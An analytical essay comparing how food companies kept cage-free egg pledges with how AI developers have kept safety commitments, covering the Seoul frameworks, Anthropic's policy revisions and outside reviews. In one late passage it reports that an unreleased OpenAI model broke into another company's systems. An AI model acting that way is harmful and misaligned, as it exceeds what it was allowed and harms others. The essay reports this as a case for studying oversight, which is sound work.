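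Cost of keeping it = price difference × eggs still to switch

Cost of breaking it = chance of being noticed × chance of a campaign × damage from the campaign

The example below uses a price difference of 22 cents a dozen. All the other inputs are invented, and the amounts are for one year.

| | Restaurant chain | Grocer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caged eggs still to switch | 10 million dozen | 200 million dozen |
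| **Cost of keeping the pledge** | **$2.2 million** | **$44 million** |
| Chance that campaigners notice | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a campaign if they do | 25% | 25% |
| Damage from a campaign | $20 million | $100 million |
| **Expected cost of breaking the pledge** | **$4 million** | **$20 million** |

The restaurant chain should keep its pledge and the grocer should break it. A 14% chance of a campaign is enough reason for the restaurant chain to keep its pledge, but the chance would have to be above 55% for the grocer to do the same.

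This result depends on the assumption that a campaign does the grocer only five times as much damage, although the grocer has 20 times as many eggs to switch. That seems plausible, because a group doesn't have 20 times as many protesters to send to a grocer. But if the damage grew in proportion to the number of eggs, to $400 million, the grocer would do better to keep its pledge.

The example probably understates the grocer's costs. Suppose it also sells 80 million dozen cage-free eggs a year at a $1 premium per dozen, which is what Bollard and Buckland found at Kroger. If it stopped selling caged eggs and charged the old caged price for its basic cage-free eggs, as chains do in Michigan, it would lose up to another $80 million a year. It could win some back by selling more organic and pasture-raised eggs.

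For most companies, the chance of a large campaign is far below 25%. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* counted 1,116 cage-free pledges due at the end of 2025. If companies missed about two-thirds of them, more than 700 pledges were broken at about the same time, and campaigners can run only two or three big campaigns at once. Šimčikas predicted this crowding. A small company may still get emails or a bad rating, but the comparison doesn't really explain why hundreds of small companies kept their pledges. Perhaps switching was so cheap for them that they needed little pressure.

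### Would customers leave?

Campaigners would matter less if customers punished broken promises themselves. In one survey, 46% of a grocer's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere over a broken pledge. The figure apparently comes from a May 2024 survey of 694 Ahold Delhaize customers, which *Disinformation on Aisle One* (Alomran and Adcox) describes.

Far fewer shoppers would probably change stores over a broken pledge than say they would. Telling an interviewer that you would switch takes no effort, while switching may mean a longer drive or higher prices, and the other store may have broken its pledge too. People also tend to give answers that make them look principled. Faunalytics calls the difference between what people say and what they buy the "vote-buy" gap.

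Respondents also learned about the broken promise from the question itself, whereas most shoppers would never hear about it. More than half of egg buyers (56%) don't know whether their store made a pledge, and companies had done little to tell them. Faunalytics' *Impact Of Corporate Commitments On Public Attitudes* found that only 10 of 75 restaurant companies had announced their pledges on Facebook.

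Shoppers also can't easily tell from the shelf that a company has broken its pledge. Alomran and Adcox report that customers mistook cartons of caged eggs for cage-free ones. Davis-Boyd (2025) reports in *Breaking Down Ahold Delhaize's Excuses for Delaying Its Cage-Free Egg Transition* that the company's egg guide did not list conventional eggs as an option.

If only the 44% of customers who know about their store's policy could react, and one in ten of the 46% who say they would leave actually did, the store would lose about 2% of its customers (0.46 × 0.44 × 0.1). This is a rough estimate, and the one in ten is a guess. Even a 2% loss would be serious for a grocer, because those customers buy the rest of their food there too. A great many grocers missed the deadline, so they probably expected to lose far fewer.

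Companies also gain little goodwill by keeping a pledge. *Cage-free in the US* notes that companies that had fulfilled their pledges hardly publicised it. A Humane League employee replied that one upmarket British supermarket didn't want to advertise that its hens kept their full beaks, in case customers asked what it had done before.

### Cost and weak demand

Cost explains why restaurants and manufacturers were generally better than grocers at keeping their pledges, since only grocery shoppers choose between a cage-free carton and a cheaper one. It doesn't explain why Costco and Trader Joe's mostly kept their pledges while Kroger did not. It also doesn't explain why companies kept far fewer broiler pledges than cage-free pledges, since meeting the Better Chicken Commitment raises production costs by roughly the same percentage as switching to cage-free eggs.

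Kroger blames demand, saying the cage-free share of the eggs its customers buy "has increased slowly". Shoppers' return to cheap eggs after the 2015 outbreak supports this. But Kroger sells only cage-free eggs in the states that require it, and customers there still buy them. Bollard and Buckland argue that shoppers want cheap eggs rather than caged ones, and prices in Michigan support them. Weak demand is therefore partly a result of how grocers price eggs.

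### Investment, contracts and competitors

A company might keep a pledge because someone has already paid for the new barns. Producers told Caputo and colleagues that they expected cage-free eggs to bring in 8% more revenue but cost at least 8% to 19% more. They were more willing to convert if the buyer offered a cost-plus contract, which covers the producer's costs and adds an agreed profit. Hellmann's, which signed multi-year contracts and met its pledge early, fits this explanation.

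But farmers own the barns, and their investment doesn't bind the companies that made the pledges. Bollard reported that British farmers were removing their enriched cages only a few years after paying for them because buyers no longer wanted the eggs. In 2026, American farmers who had built cage-free barns could not sell all their eggs as cage-free. A contract matters more than a barn because it also commits the buyer.

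Competitors can make a pledge easier to keep. Poultry News described British supermarkets "jostling for position" as their 2025 deadline approached, and most of the largest chains stopped selling caged eggs although British law still allowed enriched cages. In the US, Costco's success did not persuade Walmart or Kroger to do the same. American companies may pay more attention to what happens to companies that fall behind. The forum post *Some good news Ahold Delhaize to go cage free* says that other companies were watching the Ahold Delhaize campaign to see whether they would need to follow. Target published a new plan within weeks of the agreement, but Kroger held out.

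### Monitoring and renewed pressure

Sainsbury's shows what can happen when pressure fades. In 2010 the British supermarket promised higher welfare standards for all its own-brand fresh chicken within five years, and won an award from Compassion in World Farming. Eight years later, less than 20% of the chicken it sold met a higher standard, and the company abandoned the promise. Campaigners criticised the company publicly, but according to Šimčikas their campaign died down without winning a new pledge.

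Renewed pressure partly worked on Smithfield, the American pork producer. In 2007 it promised to phase out gestation stalls, the narrow crates that hold pregnant pigs, on its own farms over ten years. It dropped that schedule in 2009, blaming the recession. The Humane Society responded with an undercover investigation and complaints about false advertising, and in 2011 Smithfield recommitted to the 2017 deadline. In January 2018 it said it had met the goal, but it still kept pigs in individual stalls for the first five to six weeks of pregnancy.

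Campaigners found it easier to get a new pledge from Marriott than to get the company to comply. The hotel group missed a 2015 cage-free deadline with little comment. In 2018, after a single day of campaigning, it set a new deadline of 2025, which it also missed.

Pressure can't work if nobody notices that a company has failed to keep its pledge. Three months before the 2025 deadline, companies had reported no progress on 643 (58%) of the 1,116 pledges that Animal Charity Evaluators counted. Companies have also failed to report progress on other voluntary pledges. In a study that Šimčikas cites, 151 of 760 corporate pledges to stop buying products linked to deforestation were "dormant", meaning that the company had reported no progress and the pledge was either past its deadline or had no deadline and dated from 2015 or earlier.

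Trader Joe's has mostly kept its pledge, even though it wasn't reporting to EggTrack in 2024 and The Humane League had not run a follow-up campaign against it. Walmart publishes its cage-free share every year but is still at 30%.

Outsiders can't easily test how much pressure matters, because much of it is private. A Humane League employee explained in the comments on *Cage-free in the US* that the group negotiates first and campaigns publicly only if that fails. The group sometimes agrees to take down its campaign material in return for public reporting. So a company that seems to have kept its pledge without pressure may have faced a good deal of it.

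### Staff turnover

Pledges may also lapse because the people who made them leave. One advocate who works with food companies says employees first win support inside the company and then publish the pledge, which is sometimes the company's first concrete position on animal welfare. If those employees leave, their successors may see the pledge only as an expense. The closest example involves a change of owner. The parent company of the discount grocer Save A Lot made a pledge and later sold the chain, which no longer appears to have one.

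Turnover at head office can't explain why the same company keeps its pledge in one region but not in another. Unilever, for example, is fully cage-free in Europe and North America but had reached only 7% in Asia and Oceania by 2023. Supply and price are more likely reasons than turnover among regional managers. Nobody seems to have checked whether companies that replaced their managers kept fewer pledges.

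### Law

Target's stores in Chicago and Michigan are better evidence of how much law matters than Unilever's figures, which can't isolate its effect because Europe and Asia also differ in supply and prices. The stores have the same owner and the same pledge, and are close enough to buy from many of the same farms. The main difference is that Michigan bans caged eggs. Target sells only cage-free eggs there, at the price it charges for caged eggs in Chicago.

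Companies can keep a pledge without a law requiring it, though, as Costco and the British supermarkets did. Campaigners were pressing all of them, and the British chains' competitors were also giving up caged eggs at the time.

### Which explanations fit best

The egg record best supports price competition as the explanation. Companies tended to keep their pledges where customers could not easily choose a cheaper caged egg, because the egg was in a sandwich, the shop stocked few kinds, or the law had removed the alternative. Where customers could choose, a credible threat of a campaign sometimes prompted a company to act again, but so far such threats have led to new plans more often than to shelves without caged eggs.

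The effect of monitoring is harder to judge, because companies that are doing well on their pledges are also more willing to report. We can't use the regional differences to separate the effect of law from the effect of supply, because cage-free eggs are usually easier to find where the law has restricted cages.

Comparing egg pledges with broiler pledges doesn't settle the matter either. The broiler pledges had more requirements, and the public knew less about the problem they addressed. Animal Charity Evaluators adds that outsiders can see whether a barn has cages more easily than they can check most of the broiler rules. Any of these differences could have lowered the rate at which companies kept their broiler pledges, and we can't tell from the companies' records which mattered most.

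## What AI developers pledged and what they did

AI developers have made most of their safety pledges to governments or in their own policies, not to campaign groups. In 2023 they made commitments to the White House that took effect immediately. In Seoul the following year, they promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, which are policies on which dangerous abilities a developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies kept these pledges unevenly. Anthropic, which published the first such framework, has since withdrawn its promise to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards.

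### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to have employees and outsiders try to make their models misbehave, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The companies also promised to make AI-generated audio and images identifiable, report what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

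The July version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company slightly behind its best competitor could therefore keep releasing models that the pledge never covered. The September version compared each new model with the same company's best existing one, which closed most of that gap.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple did worst with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

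In this study, a company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero for it.

This matters most for model weights, since a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. The 17% is eight points out of a possible 48. Some companies may have guarded their weights well without saying so, and others had little to guard because they largely don't develop models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, so a company can evidently disclose something without revealing its defences in detail.

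Other scoring choices raised the average. Companies scored 92% on identifying AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that make no such models got full marks, much as IHG counts hotels that serve no eggs. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 52%.

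The score also doesn't show what the pledge changed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. The wording was vague enough that two scorers using the same criteria initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 scores.

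The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged about 40%. The forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped. But its members are also the largest developers, so they have the most staff to write safety documents and get the most public attention.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined later. This pledge was much easier to check than the White House commitments, because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework.

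METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracked the companies' frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, it listed published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies, or 60%. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI, 01.AI, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute.

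The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test to the original 16 signatories. It found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the pledge, leaving six (38%) that had. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The two counts differ mainly because The Midas Project also judged the frameworks' content. Meta and xAI, for example, had each published a framework but were among the ten.

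None of the eight companies that missed the deadline had fulfilled the pledge by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that month, lists the same 12 companies as METR's list from nine months earlier.

A company can also publish a framework that commits it to little. Of the 12 frameworks, nine set conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting its development. Meta limited some of its security measures to what was "commercially practicable". Google warned in its framework that it might not adopt its own safeguards unless other developers adopted similar ones. The Seoul text allowed for some of this, since it let companies change their approach if they publicly explained why.

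### Two promises with a number or a date

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date, 10 May 2025, according to TechCrunch's *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025). METR listed a finished framework by December. A small failure like this is useful evidence because xAI chose the date itself, needed nobody else's help, and had only to finish a document.

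OpenAI made a more ambitious promise in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. ("Compute" is the processing power that developers use to train and run models.) In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

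The promise gives a percentage and a period, but outsiders still can't check it. OpenAI has not published how much compute it had secured by July 2023 or how much has since gone to this kind of research. It is also unclear how much compute it promised. Suppose the company had 100 units in 2023 and has 2,000 now. A fifth of the earlier amount is 20 units, or 1% of today's total. If OpenAI may spread those 20 units over four years, it has to provide five a year. Most people who read "20%" in 2023 probably imagined much more. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time.

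### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy consisted of conditional promises. For example, if tests showed that a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place before releasing it. In 2024, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

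Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times. The table lists the changes that loosened it most, taken from the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| March 2025 | No longer promises to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
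| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks at this level |
| February 2026 | No longer promises to pause whatever competitors do | One company can't make the whole industry safe |

Some of these reasons are good, but the timing of the changes is awkward. Anthropic extended the testing interval in the same update where it admitted finishing a round of tests three days late. It narrowed the security standard in May 2025, the same month it first had to apply that standard to a model.

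The February 2026 version was a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from a stricter list of measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. It also adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are.

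Anthropic (2026) explained that it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that one company might not be able to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".

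The policy also includes an argument about competition. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The public may then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

This is a serious argument, but it applied in 2023 too. Anthropic says it expected even then that it might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone. It hoped governments would have stepped in by the time it needed those safeguards, but they had not. The promise was also becoming more likely to restrict what Anthropic could do. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, although it judged that the model had not.

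Critics regard the change as a retreat from a promise. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included it in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. Calvin objected that the new policy abandons any unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company can't show that the risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed to choices that had cost the company money, such as strong safeguards against biological weapons and a delay to its Mythos model.

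Anthropic withdrew this pledge rather than failing to meet it. It announced the change and gave its reasons, as the Seoul commitments require, and it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But a promise to pause is only useful if it still holds when pausing would hurt the company. Anyone who had relied on the 2023 version, including employees who joined because of it, was left with a weaker one. Sacrifices the company has made in other areas are evidence that it takes safety seriously, but they do not replace the promise to pause.

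### When Anthropic would still pause

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, contains two promises to delay development or release, and both depend on what competitors do. They apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

Anthropic's first promise is to wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second promise is to match the precautions of competitors with such a model before going ahead, if Anthropic has strong evidence that they can all make that argument.

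Suppose Anthropic has two close rivals, one careful and one careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not safely ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. People would worry most about a race in this situation. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and it concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know.

The policy says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. In November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This is evidence against the view that the company rewrote its policy so that it would never have to stop.

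But the pause covers only release, so development can continue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic can also reverse the pause. On 2 December the newest version on Anthropic's policy page was still the one from July, so it had not yet written the pause into its policy.

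### What the new reports have revealed

Anthropic has kept to its schedule for Risk Reports so far. It published the first in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, just within six months. It also met one of its roadmap goals early. The goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, a system that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives 6 October 2026 as the completion date. Anthropic itself compared the system with the outsiders, and it describes the roadmap's contents as public goals, not "hard commitments".

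In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had not run on conversations between its models and contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The old policy was in force for most of that time, but it is unclear whether the gap broke it, because the policy allowed different safeguards for trusted users. The public learned about the gap from the August report, which the old policy did not require.

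METR has reviewed parts of both reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the first did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the second for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

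These three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, which makes the criticism more credible. But reviewers who see only the company's own account can find weak arguments more easily than missing facts.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This time Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of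 the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be the real reason, but readers cannot examine the redacted evidence and must trust METR's judgment of it.

Outside review is still mostly voluntary. The policy requires it only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. An independent trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. Anthropic has gone beyond these requirements by inviting METR to do a review, and has begun to work with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at all leading developers.

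### What has become law

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of these pledges into legal duties. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) covers California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers Illinois.

| Law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
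| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California's law makes the Seoul promise compulsory for the developers it covers. The law, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A developer that ignores its own framework can now be breaking the law, whereas before it risked only criticism.

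But the developer still writes the framework. The law specifies which topics the framework must address, such as how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, and lets the developer decide most of the content. A developer could comply by making modest promises it is sure to keep.

Anthropic makes its voluntary promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy and covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin describes the compliance framework as weaker and says it contains nothing binding about models that the company uses only internally. If that is right, a court would probably hold Anthropic to the weaker document, and the company could still change its Responsible Scaling Policy as freely as before. Keeping the two apart has ordinary reasons, since laws define terms such as "catastrophic risk" in their own ways, but it limits how far the law backs up the voluntary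 pledge.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. The Illinois audits may matter more, because the White House and Seoul pledges left outsiders to rely on what the companies chose to publish, but the first audits are more than a year away.

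Congress could also override the state laws. In autumn 2026, a leak revealed a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin complained that the bill would displace significant parts of the state laws, and Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The November essay proposes a federal law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

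Governments have continued to collect voluntary pledges. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to warn each other about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", so a company could refuse every outside test by saying that none was appropriate. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call has no deadline. It also sets no common limit on risk.

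## How far the egg record predicts the fate of AI pledges

The egg record is a fairly good guide to AI pledges that are cheap to keep and easy to check, such as a promise to publish a document by a certain date. It is a weaker guide to promises to hold back a dangerous model, because keeping them can cost far more than switching to cage-free eggs, and outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has broken them.

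### The 2023 debate

People who work on AI safety at first saw the cage-free campaigns as an encouraging example. In *Corporate campaigns work*, Harris (2023) argued that the field should copy them. AI safety had expert policy groups and a few groups calling for a halt to AI development, but no permanent staff whose job was to press particular companies. Part of Harris's evidence was that food companies had met 88% of the pledges then due. That figure came well before the much worse results for 2025.

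In the comments, a campaigner who had recently left The Humane League raised two doubts. A food company can calculate what cage-free eggs will cost, and the amount is fairly small, but an AI company's losses from falling behind might have no upper limit. A campaign would then have to do enormous damage to the company before giving in became cheaper. The campaigner also thought the requests available to campaigners were too vague. A promise of outside audits means little until someone has decided what the audits involve, who conducts them and which models they cover. Companies like vague promises, and the White House commitments of that summer looked like an example.

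Harris answered that a race also gives campaigners leverage, since even a short disruption could seriously hurt a developer that fears falling behind. The campaigner largely accepted this. Harris agreed that vague pledges were a risk but did not think they made campaigns much less promising.

The campaigner proposed that developers promise to use whatever tests a trusted body later approved. Broiler campaigners had similarly got companies to promise to use breeds that a certifier would approve once its research was finished. Companies could sign before anyone knew which birds they would have to buy, and breed became the main obstacle. AI developers that promise to pass tests nobody has designed yet might also back out when they see the cost.

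The campaigner, Johnston, went on to found The Midas Project, which publicly criticises AI companies that lag on safety. It began with smaller developers, just as animal groups had started by getting local restaurants to stop serving foie gras and worked up to McDonald's, though Johnston admits that there is less time with AI. Johnston also points out that criticism can backfire, because a company may be criticised more after publishing a decent but inadequate safety policy than it was before publishing anything. Radisson had a similar experience with its low cage-free figures.

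Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made a more cautious case for copying the egg campaigns in a July 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said the campaigns worked only because the changes were cheap for the companies. He argued that AI developers are bigger and probably readier to ignore protesters, so campaigners would have to spend more of their effort finding cheap safety measures to ask for. Pressure might then work through employees and recruits, who care how responsible a company looks. The host objected that xAI was still hiring after the press reported that its model had called itself Hitler.

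Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and a strategy built on measures that take little money or effort suits AI companies. But he has said that the risk from AI can't become low unless government policy plays an important part.

### The argument and its premises

The record of the 2025 pledges suggests a less hopeful argument than Harris's:

1. Food companies and AI developers both made voluntary promises in public.
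2. Keeping those promises costs money.
3. A company that keeps its promise may lose business to competitors that don't.
4. Breaking a promise costs a company little unless outsiders find out.
5. Under these conditions, food companies tended to keep the cheap promises and to miss or drop the expensive ones.
6. AI developers will therefore do the same.

Both kinds of promise were voluntary, but the companies made them to different people. A food company usually made its pledge to an advocacy group that might come back and protest. AI developers made their 2023 commitments to the Biden White House, which has since left office, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody set up a way to monitor them. But some AI developers say they take the dangers seriously, and they compete for staff partly on that basis, whereas few grocers ever recruited purchasing staff by promising to treat hens well.

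The cost of keeping an AI promise ranges from almost nothing to billions of dollars. Publishing a framework takes some staff time. Monitoring costs more, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts it at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. That is close to the 24% that cage-free housing adds to the cost of an egg.

Holding back a model can cost far more. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year. A six-week delay would cost about $1.2 billion if customers wait for the model. If a tenth of that business goes to a competitor for good, the delay would cost another $1 billion every year after that. A grocer can estimate what cage-free eggs will cost it next year, but a developer can't know in advance how many customers it will lose.

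Developers have accepted some of these costs anyway. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay in January. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), although the rise doesn't show what the delay will eventually cost.

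These delays are evidence against the simple prediction that developers will never give up anything for safety. One reason may be that an unsafe model can harm the company that built it, by breaking into its systems or exposing it to lawsuits, while caged hens don't harm a grocer in these ways.

Competition is a bigger problem for AI promises than for egg pledges, because a competitor can cancel out the benefit as well as take customers. If nine of ten equal-sized grocers give up caged eggs, 90% of the hens benefit, whatever the tenth does. But if nine of ten developers stop their models from helping to make biological weapons, an attacker can still use the tenth developer's model. When the host raised this, Karnofsky replied that one company's safety measures can spread to others and that partial progress is still worth having. His reply is more convincing for accidents than for attacks,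 because fewer unsafe models mean fewer chances of an accident, while an attacker can look for the model with the weakest safeguards.

AI developers therefore have an argument for dropping a promise that isn't available to grocers. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it said that pausing alone might leave the public no safer. Kroger can't make the same argument about cage-free eggs, because switching would help its suppliers' hens even if Walmart kept selling caged eggs.

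### What outsiders can check

A cage-free egg pledge is about as easy to check as a corporate promise can be. Whether a barn has cages is plain to see, and anyone with a company's purchase records could work out its cage-free share. Animal Charity Evaluators expects campaigns to do better when the request is "simple, tangible, and auditable", and gives cage-free eggs as its example.

AI pledges vary much more in how far outsiders can check them.

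| Who can check | AI pledges | Closest food equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit; publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Publish a yearly progress report |
| Someone with inside access | Protect model weights; test models for dangerous abilities; spend 20% of compute on safety research | Buy only cage-free eggs |
| Nobody for certain, because it depends on judgment | Stop work on a model whose risks the company can't reduce enough; wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Go cage-free if eggs are "affordable" |

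A promise to publish a document by a date is even easier to check than a cage-free pledge, because nobody needs the company's records. METR could list the Seoul signatories that had published a framework by looking for the documents, though judging whether a framework is good takes more work.

Promises about testing and security are harder to check because the evidence is inside the company. A company may say little about how it protects model weights because secrecy can help protect them. Silence about rewards for outsiders who report flaws more strongly suggests a broken promise, since those rewards work only if people know about them. Eight of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues assessed scored zero on offering such rewards, and most of those eight had probably not kept that commitment.

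Even basic facts about an AI company can be in dispute. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Accounts of Anthropic's November delay also differ. Eadicicco describes a pause in the general release of new models, while TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), reported that Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage of building a model. If TechCrunch is right, the company has slowed some of its development as well as its releases.

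Inside access would settle some of these questions, as it would for eggs. As an easier improvement, Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done about each part of it. Outsiders would still have to trust the report, but they could see which parts the company had left out.

No amount of access can fully settle whether a company kept a promise that depends on judgment. Tech Monitor reported that companies at Seoul promised to end research on any AI whose risks they could not mitigate. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if the chance that it causes a catastrophe is below 1%. The developer estimates 0.5% and releases the model, while outside reviewers estimate 3%. Even if the reviewers are right, there is a 97% chance that the model causes no catastrophe, so the absence of one would not show that the developer kept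 its promise.

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind over its model Astra. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September and acknowledged that the model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened the protections. OpenAI added safeguards, but it also decided for itself that they were strong enough.

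### Other differences between eggs and AI

Only 20 companies have signed the Seoul commitments, compared with more than 2,800 that have made cage-free pledges. Campaigners can watch 20 companies closely, and a developer that misses a deadline can't go unnoticed among 700 others. But each company changes the Seoul compliance rate by five percentage points, so the rate is a poor predictor of what the next company will do.

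AI developers also have more control over whether they keep their promises than food companies do. McDonald's had to wait for farmers to build barns, and hotel groups often could not tell franchisees which eggs to buy. A developer writes its own framework and runs its own tests, so it can't blame a supplier if it misses a publication date. Security is a partial exception, since Anthropic says the strictest protections may be more than any one company can achieve.

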